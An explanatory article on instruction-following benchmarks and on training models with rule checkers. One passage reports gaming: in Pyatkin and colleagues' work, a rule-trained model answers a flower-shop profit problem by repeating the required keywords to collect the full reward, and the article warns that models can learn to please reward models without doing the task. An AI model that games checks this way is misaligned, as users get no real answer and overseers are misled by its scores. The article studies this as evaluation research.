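A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those its designers could have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent prompts right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 300 prompts, the size of IFBench, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±4.5 points. Halving that margin would take 1,200 prompts. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples of 300, the margin is about ±6.4 points. It is usually smaller if both models answer the same prompts, because the same ones tend to be difficult for both.

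In Eliav's test, each model wrote 160 responses for each number of rules. At 20 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7.5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±9 points if the responses are independent, so the result doesn't establish which model is better.

Counting rules instead of prompts can make a result look more precise than it is. If each of the 300 prompts has three rules, the formula with *n* = 900 gives ±2.6 points. But rules in the same response can fail together, so the 900 rules provide less information than 900 separate prompts would. Kutomanov cites work on other benchmarks with related questions, where the correct standard error was up to three times the simple estimate. It is safer to calculate one score per prompt and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between those scores.

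Running each prompt several times reduces the noise from variation in a model's responses, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Goldstein and colleagues address both by averaging eight runs of each prompt and calculating the margin of error from the differences between prompts. A margin calculated this way does not include errors in the checkers, which can shift a score by the same amount no matter how many prompts are used.

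## New rules, new wording and training on the checks

A margin of error covers only other prompts with the same kinds of rule. A model may follow all 25 of IFEval's rule types well and still fail a type it wasn't trained on, which matters to anyone who writes their own rules for a quiz.

### IFBench and its unseen rules

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar rules. They asked people who use language models what rules they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills, and kept those that a short Python function could check. The resulting 58 types of rule cover counts, ratios, formats, words, sentences and copying from the prompt. One requires two statements for every question. Each of the 300 prompts adds one or two rules to a real user's request from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chats. Annotators checked that every rule suited its request.

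When IFBench appeared in 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, as did some models with only two billion parameters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench's new rules.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's rule types, learning those types instead of a general skill. Developers' reports offer some support, since many describe training on synthetic instructions, and the report on Nemotron-4 340B describes building them from IFEval's list of rules. But the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult rules. A model that had never practised either set would probably do worse on IFBench too.

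### Scores in late 2026

The best IFBench scores are now above 80%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published its own figures in August.

| Model | IFBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium reasoning) | 83.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
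| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.5% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.1% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.1% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 62.5% | Qwen |

The two sets of figures may not be comparable, because Qwen's model card doesn't name a scoring mode. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies loose prompt-level accuracy, averaged over five runs of 294 prompts. The difference between first and second place is about one prompt.

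In May 2026, Ai2, which developed IFBench, still described the capability the benchmark tests as "stubborn". A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models.

A benchmark can therefore be saturated well below 100%. The remaining 17% may come from rules that are hard for every current model, but it may also include ambiguous prompts and checker errors. The only way to find out is to read the failed responses.

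A high score also isn't a good sign of general ability. MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the June version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points on IFBench but trailed it by 9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Some developers may have trained more on these kinds of rules. The quality of some models' answers may also fall more when they follow a rule, which would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that the models with the highest rule scores tended to have the largest drops in quality.

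IFEval is closer to its ceiling. GPT-5 reached 95.9% in 2025, which means it failed 22 of the 541 prompts. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open model in June 2026, with 95.0%. The two models differ by only about five prompts, so IFEval can't rank strong models, though it can still identify a weak one.

### Cousin prompts

Even with familiar rules, a high score may depend on the exact prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* tests this with IFEval++, which starts from IFEval's 541 prompts, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. It adds nine variants of each prompt, called cousin prompts. Three methods each produce three of the nine.

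| Method | What changes | Variant of the sleep prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | Asks for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words |
| Distractor | An extra rule, which the checker ignores | Also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The rule's value, or the task if the rule has no value | Asks for around 450 words |

A language model writes the variants, and GPT-5-mini screens them with the checkers' code in its prompt. In a trial, this screening caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

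The idea came from a pilot test in which Qwen3-8B received 48 requests with word limits from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second.

The benchmark's main measure is reliable@*k*. For one group of *k* related prompts with responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{pass}(y_j) = k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

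where $\text{pass}(y_j)$ is 1 if the response follows every rule that the checkers test and 0 if it doesn't. The reported score is the average over all 541 groups. With *k* = 1, it is ordinary prompt-level accuracy. With *k* = 10, a model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

The test covered 46 models. In each of the table's three middle columns, a group counts as passed if the model passes the original and the three variants from one method.

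| Model | Original only | Rephrasing | Distractor | Reconfiguration | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its original score, the smallest drop of any model, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8%, the largest. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on all ten prompts.

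Part of each drop is expected because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), but it actually scored 78.4%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, but the model scored 22.2%. Both models were more consistent within groups than independent attempts would be, so a large drop doesn't by itself mean that a model is sensitive to wording.

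IFEval++ uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so repeating a prompt would normally produce the same response. A slight change in wording can still change whether a borderline response passes. As a control, the benchmark could also include ten random responses to each original prompt. Comparing the variation among those responses with the variation between cousins would help separate the causes.

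Some of the cousin prompts also change more than the wording. An extra rule gives the model more to do, and "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". The rephrased prompts are the fairest test of wording, and GPT-5 lost only 5.5 points on them.

In the same paper, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on new cousins of IFEval's prompts raised its score on all ten prompts to more than 45%, while fine-tuning on general instruction data slightly lowered it. But only exact matches to test prompts were filtered out of the training data, so the model trained on prompts very similar to those in the test, and the gain may not extend to other requests.

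### Checkers as a training signal

A checker can train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program's verdict becomes the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a version called GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt that contains one or more rules.
2. The checkers test every response.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a reward for each response.
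4. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

For a prompt with *n* rules, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's reward for rule *i*, $m_i$ is a multiplier and $w_i$ is a weight. If a pass is worth 1 and every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is simply the number of rules followed. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response does the task.

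The training prompts combined ordinary requests with rules from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. The new types, called IFTrain, don't overlap with those in IFBench. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

### What helped with new rules

Training with up to five or six rules per prompt worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three rules and IFBench's have at most two.

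Training on a wider variety of rules also helped. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all 29 IFTrain rule types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25. IFBench scores depended less on the number of IFEval types, as one would expect if practising a type mainly improves performance on that type.

Parameter values mattered even when the rule types were familiar. In one setting, the training and test values didn't overlap. For example, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

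Leaving all the length rules or all the keyword rules out of training lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out the rules on upper and lower case, or those on format, had little effect.

The training method affected IFEval scores much more than IFBench scores. Using the same prompts, checkers and starting model, Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% to 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%). A developer who looked only at IFEval would greatly overestimate GRPO's advantage on new rules.

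The full recipe did better on new rules. Its effects are clearest for Tülu 3 8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model already trained to answer requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (rule types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new rule types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

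The model's IFBench score rose by 19 points even though it hadn't trained on IFBench's rule types, so it did learn something more general. However, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote both sets of new rules, and they designed the training set to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests, so the model had already practised many of the underlying skills.

Ai2 later saw a similar pattern in a larger model. After a longer reinforcement learning run, Olmo 3.1 32B Think gained more than 20 points on IFBench and more than 4 on IFEval, according to an Ai2 blog post quoted by VentureBeat.

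### Keywords instead of an answer

AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Tülu's score on this benchmark fell by more than a third after the training on rules. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 rated how well responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts fitted the requests when the rules were left out of those requests. It gave higher ratings to the responses from before the training on both benchmarks.

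Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every 1-yuan price cut sells 25 more. The model had to find the price cut that gives the highest profit while following four rules:

- use the word "interview" at least five times
- write at least 972 words
- include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder"
- highlight at least six sections

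The correct solution is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model instead wrote the five required words in bold, over and over. If repeated enough times, these words satisfy all four rules and earn the full reward, while a correct solution that misses one rule earns less.

The same thing could happen to a model trained on quiz rules. The checkers for the photosynthesis request would give full marks to a stem that reads only "Which of the following", followed by the options "a", "b", "c" and "d". Training also rewards any output that a checker accepts by mistake.

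The effect extends beyond one small model. Pyatkin and colleagues compared rule accuracy with the judge's ratings for four existing models on IFBench. The relationship was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that the model tended to put the rules ahead of the request.

### A second reward for answering the question

To repair this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, a program trained on preferences that scores how good a response is overall. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

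$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A response that follows no rules gets no credit for quality.

The table applies the formula to the flower-shop prompt, with one point per rule. The reward model is assumed to score a good solution above 7 and the repeated keywords below 7.

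| Response | Rules followed | Reward from checkers | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated keywords | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Good solution | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Good solution | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Good solution | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A good solution can now miss one rule, but not two, and still beat the repeated keywords. Quality is worth a fixed 1.5 points, so it makes up a smaller share of the total reward as the number of rules grows. Dividing the checkers' reward by the number of rules would avoid this.

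With the second reward, Tülu recovered most of its lost quality but gave up much of its progress on rules.

| Test | Before training | Checkers only | Checkers and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues describe the repaired model as slightly worse at following instructions. That is reasonable for IFEval, but on IFBench the model lost about three quarters of the gain. Some of this may be because it was trained less, for 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt instead of the standard 2,000 steps and 16 responses. The results don't establish how much rule-following a model must give up to keep its answers useful.

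### How checkers change what a model tries

Training on a checker can also make a model almost stop producing some kinds of response. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on either maths problems or IFTrain's rules, then tested each on the other skill. They drew 32 responses to every prompt and measured the average pass rate and the share of prompts with at least one pass.

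After maths training, the two measures moved in opposite directions on the instruction-following benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Average pass rate | At least one pass in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

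This can happen when a model becomes more consistent in both success and failure. Suppose it passes each of ten prompts half the time. After training, it always passes six of them and never passes the other four. Its average rises from 50% to 60%, but the number of prompts it can pass at all falls from ten to six.

The second measure matters more for software that retries failed outputs, because retrying can't help with a prompt that the model never passes. The small Qwen3-4B beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score on IFEval++ when it had three attempts per prompt and a checker to pick out the passes.

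Training on rules also made the models less likely to solve competition maths problems within 4 to 32 attempts. They began their responses with an answer instead of a step-by-step derivation. The rule checkers don't test whether an answer is correct, so the training doesn't reward keeping the derivation.

Wei and colleagues traced most of the change to the first few tokens. On the maths problems, the rule-trained models' preferred first token had an average probability of only 1.9% in one original model and 0.4% in the other. Controlling how a response began changed how often the models found the right answer. The loss in accuracy therefore seems to come largely from how the models start their responses, and less from weaker mathematical ability.

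The effect of rule training was hard to undo with more training. When Wei and colleagues followed rule training with maths training, the share of problems that the model answered correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. GRPO gets almost no training signal from a problem when all the responses to it receive the same reward. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

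### Designing a test that is harder to train for

Pyatkin and colleagues released separate training rules so that developers wouldn't need to train on the test. But the IFBench checkers are also public, so developers can still train on them. It is safer for a benchmark designer to publish some rule types and keep others private.

Splitting the rule types at random would also address the main weakness in the comparison between IFEval and IFBench. With enough types, the public and private halves should be about equally difficult for a model that has seen neither. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably learned those types. A few private types should also test a skill that the public half lacks, since learning one rule may improve a model's results on others that need the same skill.

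The same approach works for values and wording. For a quiz benchmark, the split might be:

| | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Rule types | Number of options, banned words, opening phrase | Options in alphabetical order, no two options with the same first letter |
| Values | Three to five options | Six options |
| Wording | "Give exactly four options." | "I need four choices, no more and no fewer." |

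The designer should report results on rephrased prompts separately from results on prompts with changed rules. Sampling several responses to the same wording would provide the control that IFEval++ lacks.

Neither IFEval nor IFEval++ scores task quality, so it needs a separate score. For quiz questions, subject experts could rate a sample, and an LLM judge could compare each output with the same model's answer to the request without the rules. The judge should differ from any reward model used in training, because a model can also learn to get high scores from the reward model without doing the task better.

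A benchmark should directly count the responses that are both correct and compliant, because separate averages don't show how often the same response is both. If 90% of a model's questions follow the rules and 80% are good questions, anywhere from 70% to 80% could be both. Wei and colleagues found that gains in maths or rule-following only partly carried over to responses that met both criteria.

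## Strict rules and realistic requests

A rule that is kept private is hard to train for, but a model's score on it is useful only if the score reflects how the model handles the rules people set. One IFBench rule requires every Nth word of the response to be in French. A teacher is much more likely to ask for a friendly question, but no short program can recognize whether a question is friendly.

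Some requests are both realistic and easy to check. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a chatbot user who wanted a four-semester study plan. Each semester had to contain exactly four courses from a list of 16, with no repeats, and Precalculus had to come before Calculus I. A program can check all of these rules, and breaking any of them would cause a real problem for a student.

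### The case for contrived rules

Other IFBench rules require words whose lengths are prime numbers, or words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. A model almost never follows such a rule by accident, so a pass shows that it responded to the rule.

Models can often satisfy more natural rules without seeing them. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini write articles from a short task description, without showing it the constraints they planned to test. The articles met 20–30% of the constraints based on one existing article, and 50–60% of the more general constraints based on two.

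Contrived rules can also isolate a skill. If a model uses an eight-letter word where only prime lengths are allowed, the mistake can't be due to a lack of biology knowledge. Few texts follow such rules, so a model is unlikely to have memorized one, at least until developers start training on the rule.

Contrived rules don't always give the clear verdict that supporters can also cite in their favor. Anyone can count the letters in a word, but a checker for the French rule has to decide whether words that exist in both languages, such as "table" and "nature", count as English or French.

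### The case against them

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". They attribute this to their focus on rules that code can check, which excludes many of the constraints people write.

A more serious objection is that an odd rule can spoil the answer. In one example, a model has to write a tiramisu recipe without using any word twice. A normal recipe repeats "the", "add" and "mascarpone", so following the rule makes the recipe worse, and a user might well prefer a model that breaks it. A realistic rule usually makes the answer more useful, as when a student asks for a literature review of at most 150 words.

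Real requests can also be unclear, and then the best response may be a question, which Skripko's test told models never to ask.

### What people ask for

Lior and colleagues started with a million conversations that people had with chatbots on public websites in 2023. They selected English requests that contained constraints, excluded coding tasks, and used GPT-4o to split each request into individual constraints. This produced 7,523 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each.

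They sorted the constraints into eight types. The last column is a rough judgement of what code could do with each example.

| Type | Example | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Only if the wording is fixed |
| Focus or emphasis | Focus on a policy's economic impact | No |
| Length | Write a poem of 16 lines | Yes |
| Format and structure | Give each restaurant's name, then its description | Mostly |
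| Editing | Copy the sentences without paraphrasing | Yes, by comparing the texts |
| Style and tone | Be professional and encouraging | No |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | No |
| Quality | Make sure the answer is not biased | No |

The first two types were the most common, and code handles neither of them well. Even a rule that looks countable can be hard for code to check. The request for the puppy poem also asked for two lines of dialogue from the puppy's new family, and code could count the quotations but couldn't tell who was speaking.

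Lior and colleagues used an LLM judge for every constraint and don't report how many a program could check. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), which had split a smaller set of real requests in the same way, calls rule-based evaluation "infeasible" for those requests. That is too sweeping, since a program can count the lines of a poem. The share of constraints a program can check also depends on who writes the requests. Mao and Chen's figure of over 80% came from developers' prompts, and developers often need output that other software can read.

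The strongest of the 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, missed at least one constraint in 25–30% of the requests. They had the most trouble with length, especially exact counts, and the least with focus. So at least some of the rules that code checks best are both realistic and difficult. But DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses, and language models often miscount, so code would give a more reliable failure rate for length.

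### 1,446 rules from real conversations

*SEQUOR* used the same million conversations but kept only rules about the form, style or structure of a response. A language model extracted the rules, and software removed near-duplicates, offensive text and rules in other languages. Three LLM judges then applied three filters, testing each rule on 100 sample tasks per filter.

| Filter | A rule stays if | Example of a rule it removes |
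|---|---|---|
| Widely applicable | Every judge finds that it suits at least 70% of the tasks | "Your answer must include a Python function definition." |
| Not trivial | Every judge finds that at least 70% of answers written without the rule break it | "Answer in proper English." |
| Not subjective | All the judges agree on at least 70% of the answers | "Write a creative response." |

Some of the 1,446 remaining rules are as odd as those in IFBench. One requires replacing every "c" with a "b", and another bans words of more than nine letters. Real users do set contrived rules, but the filters make these look more common than they are by removing rules that models follow anyway and rules that suit only one topic. People trying out a chatbot in 2023 may also have set stranger rules than people using one for work.

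Code could check roughly a third of the paper's 50 examples, including a ban on the word "and" and a JSON object with five named fields. The list also includes "All responses must be snarky", which passed the filter for subjectivity. Three models may give the same verdict on whether a response is snarky even when a person would judge it differently.

In the benchmark, the model gpt-oss-120B judges every response, one rule at a time. To test this judge, two stronger models wrote answers that deliberately followed or broke a rule. The judge correctly classified 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers. Some of the rejected answers may have broken the rule, because people inspected only some of them. If they were all false rejections, a model that always followed its rule would score about 88%. With three rules and independent errors, it would score about 69% (0.883³).

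The test consists of 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. A response passes if it follows every rule in force at that point. The table shows the change in pass rate from the first turn to the last, in percentage points.

| Rules in the conversation | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Gemma 3 4B | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from the start | −10.5 | −35.5 | −54.5 | −26.1 |
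| Three from the start | −24.4 | −41.5 | −62.0 | −37.5 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | −11.5 | −45.5 | −44.5 | −22.7 |
| One, with a second and third added ten turns apart | −40.0 | −59.5 | −93.5 | −65.4 |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | −9.0 | −41.0 | −48.0 | −27.2 |

Part of the drop in the fourth row comes from the test's design, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. But once all three rules applied, models also did worse on average than when they had received all three at the start.

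When a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, which suggests that models lose track of older rules. Some models couldn't fit the whole conversation in their context window, so the software dropped the earliest turns. The dropped turns can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell in the mixed conversations, where every current rule was at most 15 turns old.

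Xu and colleagues found that conversation length had no effect, but they tested conversations of at most ten turns. So a teacher who asks for dozens of quiz questions in one chat should probably repeat the rules from time to time.

### Rules that give away the answer

Designers can also base rules on existing texts. In a common method, a language model reads an article and lists constraints that the article meets, so at least one text satisfies the whole list. But Sharma and colleagues found that the constraints often copy details from the article, and the tested model can pass by repeating them. One constraint required the model to begin by "describing high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska", which nearly supplies the opening sentence. Few users would know what they wanted in such detail before the article was written.

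Sharma and colleagues instead used pairs of similar articles and kept only constraints that both articles met. The Alaska constraint became "Begin with a scene that involves students participating in a protest". They then made a constraint harder only if an article written without that constraint already met it.

GPT-5 Mini followed 78.2% of the resulting constraints, down from 89.7% with the common method. The constraints also seemed more natural. Two experts compared them with constraints written by people and preferred the generated ones in 48% of comparisons, up from 36%. But this is weak evidence, because the experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

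To find constraints that a model had met only superficially, Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a summary a quarter as long as each article still met them. For news, Claude Sonnet 4.5's full articles met 85.2% of the constraints, but the summaries met only 22.7%. For GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 78.5% for full articles and 36.1% for summaries. So Claude followed more constraints, but fewer of them were central to its articles. But this test is too harsh on constraints about details, because a good summary leaves details out.

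Quiz rules can have the same problem. The rule "Mention stomata in the stem and make 'carbon dioxide' the answer" leaves little of the question to write. A rule based on two existing questions might be "ask about a substance that enters or leaves the leaf". That is closer to what a teacher would say, but a simple checker can no longer verify that a question follows the rule.

### Borrowing rules from real specifications

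One way to keep the exact check is to use rules that an organization or profession already applies. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for programming in *SWE-IF*, starting with more than 800 rules from the linter Ruff, which checks code for style and common mistakes. They removed rules that overlapped, rarely applied or were too easy, added some about documentation, and ended up with 30. One limits line length, typically to 79 or 88 characters, and another sets the format of the documentation.

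When a single prompt gave five realistic rules for an everyday programming task, the best of 31 models followed all five in 46.75% of tasks. The rules also reduced the share of programs that worked by about 6% on average.

A rule taken from a real source can still be unrealistic if the designers choose extreme values for it. Zhong and colleagues recommend a limit of two to four branches (points where the program chooses between actions) per function, which many programmers would find too strict. For quizzes, designers could take rules from the limits of an app, such as the 12-character limit on labels in Claude's AskUserQuestion tool, or from the item-writing rules that exam writers already use.

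### Allowing a tolerance

People often don't mean a number exactly. In an example from Lior and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of 100 words, and the judge checks whether it has "around 100 words". Most people would accept 103 words, but it is less clear whether they would accept 115. A program needs a limit. If the target is $N$ words, the response has $n$ and the tolerance is $t$, the response passes when

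$$|n - N| \le tN.$$

With a tolerance of 10%, a response to a request for 100 words passes if it has 90 to 110 words. Every response still gets a pass or a fail rather than partial credit.

One IFBench prompt asks for a given overlap with a reference text and states the tolerance, "±2%". Stating the tolerance is fair to the model, but few people would write a request that way. If the prompt only says "about 100 words", the designers can calculate scores with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. If the models stay in the same order, the choice of tolerance hardly matters for comparing them. A wider tolerance also lets more responses pass by chance, which makes it more important to measure how often responses pass when the prompt omits the rule.

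Some numbers need no tolerance, such as the number of options a quiz app can display.

An LLM judge can check the remaining rules, such as those on tone, but its errors affect the score. The judge in Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark, for example, reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human verdicts. Borrowing a specification keeps the check exact but covers only what somebody has already written down, and a tolerance helps only with quantities. A realistic benchmark will probably need all three methods.

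### Which photosynthesis rules would a teacher set?

| Rule | Would a teacher set it? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| JSON with a stem, options and an answer | No, but a quiz app would | The app can't read anything else |
| Exactly four options | Yes | The app or answer sheet has four spaces |
| No "light" | Sometimes | The word would give the answer away |
| Opening with "Which of the following" | Rarely | A style guide might require it |

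The item-writing rule against repeating words from the stem in the correct option is closer to what the teacher wants than a ban on "light", and it works for any question. Code can check this by searching the stem for the main words of the correct option.

A teacher might write something more like this, with the app adding its own instructions about the JSON fields:

> Write a multiple-choice question on photosynthesis for 13-year-olds. Give four options of at most 40 characters each, because that is all the app can show. Don't give the answer away in the question. Add an explanation of about 50 words.

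| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Four options of at most 40 characters | Code, with no tolerance |
| An explanation of about 50 words | Code, accepting 40 to 60 words |
| No clues to the answer | Code for repeated words, a judge for other clues |
| Suitable for 13-year-olds | A judge, after comparing its verdicts with teachers' |

The benchmark should report the results from code and from the judge separately, so that the judge's mistakes don't affect the exact scores.

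### Do contrived scores predict real compliance?

The evidence that seems most favourable comes from Lior and colleagues, who found a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between models' rankings on real users' requests and their rankings on IFEval. If there are no ties, the two rankings order 95% of pairs of models the same way.

But the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was even higher, at 0.96. IFEval may therefore predict compliance with real requests only because better models do better on almost everything. Such agreement is easy to find when models differ as much as these did, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Comparing models of similar general ability would be more informative.

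Among strong models, scores on one kind of rule can be a poor predictor of scores on another. Kimi K3 and three other leading models scored similarly on most of Goldstein and colleagues' rule types, but on rules about code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and the others scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

Zhong and colleagues compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On everyday programming tasks, models' scores for following rules matched the ratings better than their shares of working programs did. On contest problems, the shares of working programs matched better.

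A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings best. However, Zhong and colleagues chose the weights using those same ratings, and the possible weights included each score alone, so the best mixture could not do worse than either. Their comparison supports realistic rules but doesn't test whether contrived rules would have predicted the votes just as well.

Training studies give more direct evidence, and it is less favourable to contrived rules. Goldstein and colleagues compared training on their own document-writing tasks with training on IFTrain, Pyatkin and colleagues' training rules. Training on IFTrain barely improved results on the document-writing tasks and lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts. Training on the document-writing tasks, which also reward the required content, did not lower AdvancedIF scores.

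Peng and colleagues trained a model using both code checks and an LLM judge, then repeated the training using only one of them at a time. CFBench is a set of Chinese prompts with ten kinds of constraint, many of which code cannot check.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code and judge | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Judge only | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Training with code checks improved scores on IFEval but not on CFBench, where removing the judge lowered the score by 13 points. This suggests that training on checkable rules doesn't carry over well to other kinds of rules. Even if checkable rules are poor training material, they can still be useful for testing models that haven't trained on them.

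None of these studies tests contrived and realistic rules for quiz questions on the same models. A benchmark designer could do so by pairing realistic rules with contrived ones that need similar skills and are about equally hard. For example, the designer could pair the 40-character limit on options with a rule that every option must have an odd number of characters. If scores on the contrived rules predicted scores on the realistic ones among models of similar general ability, the case for using contrived rules would be much stronger.
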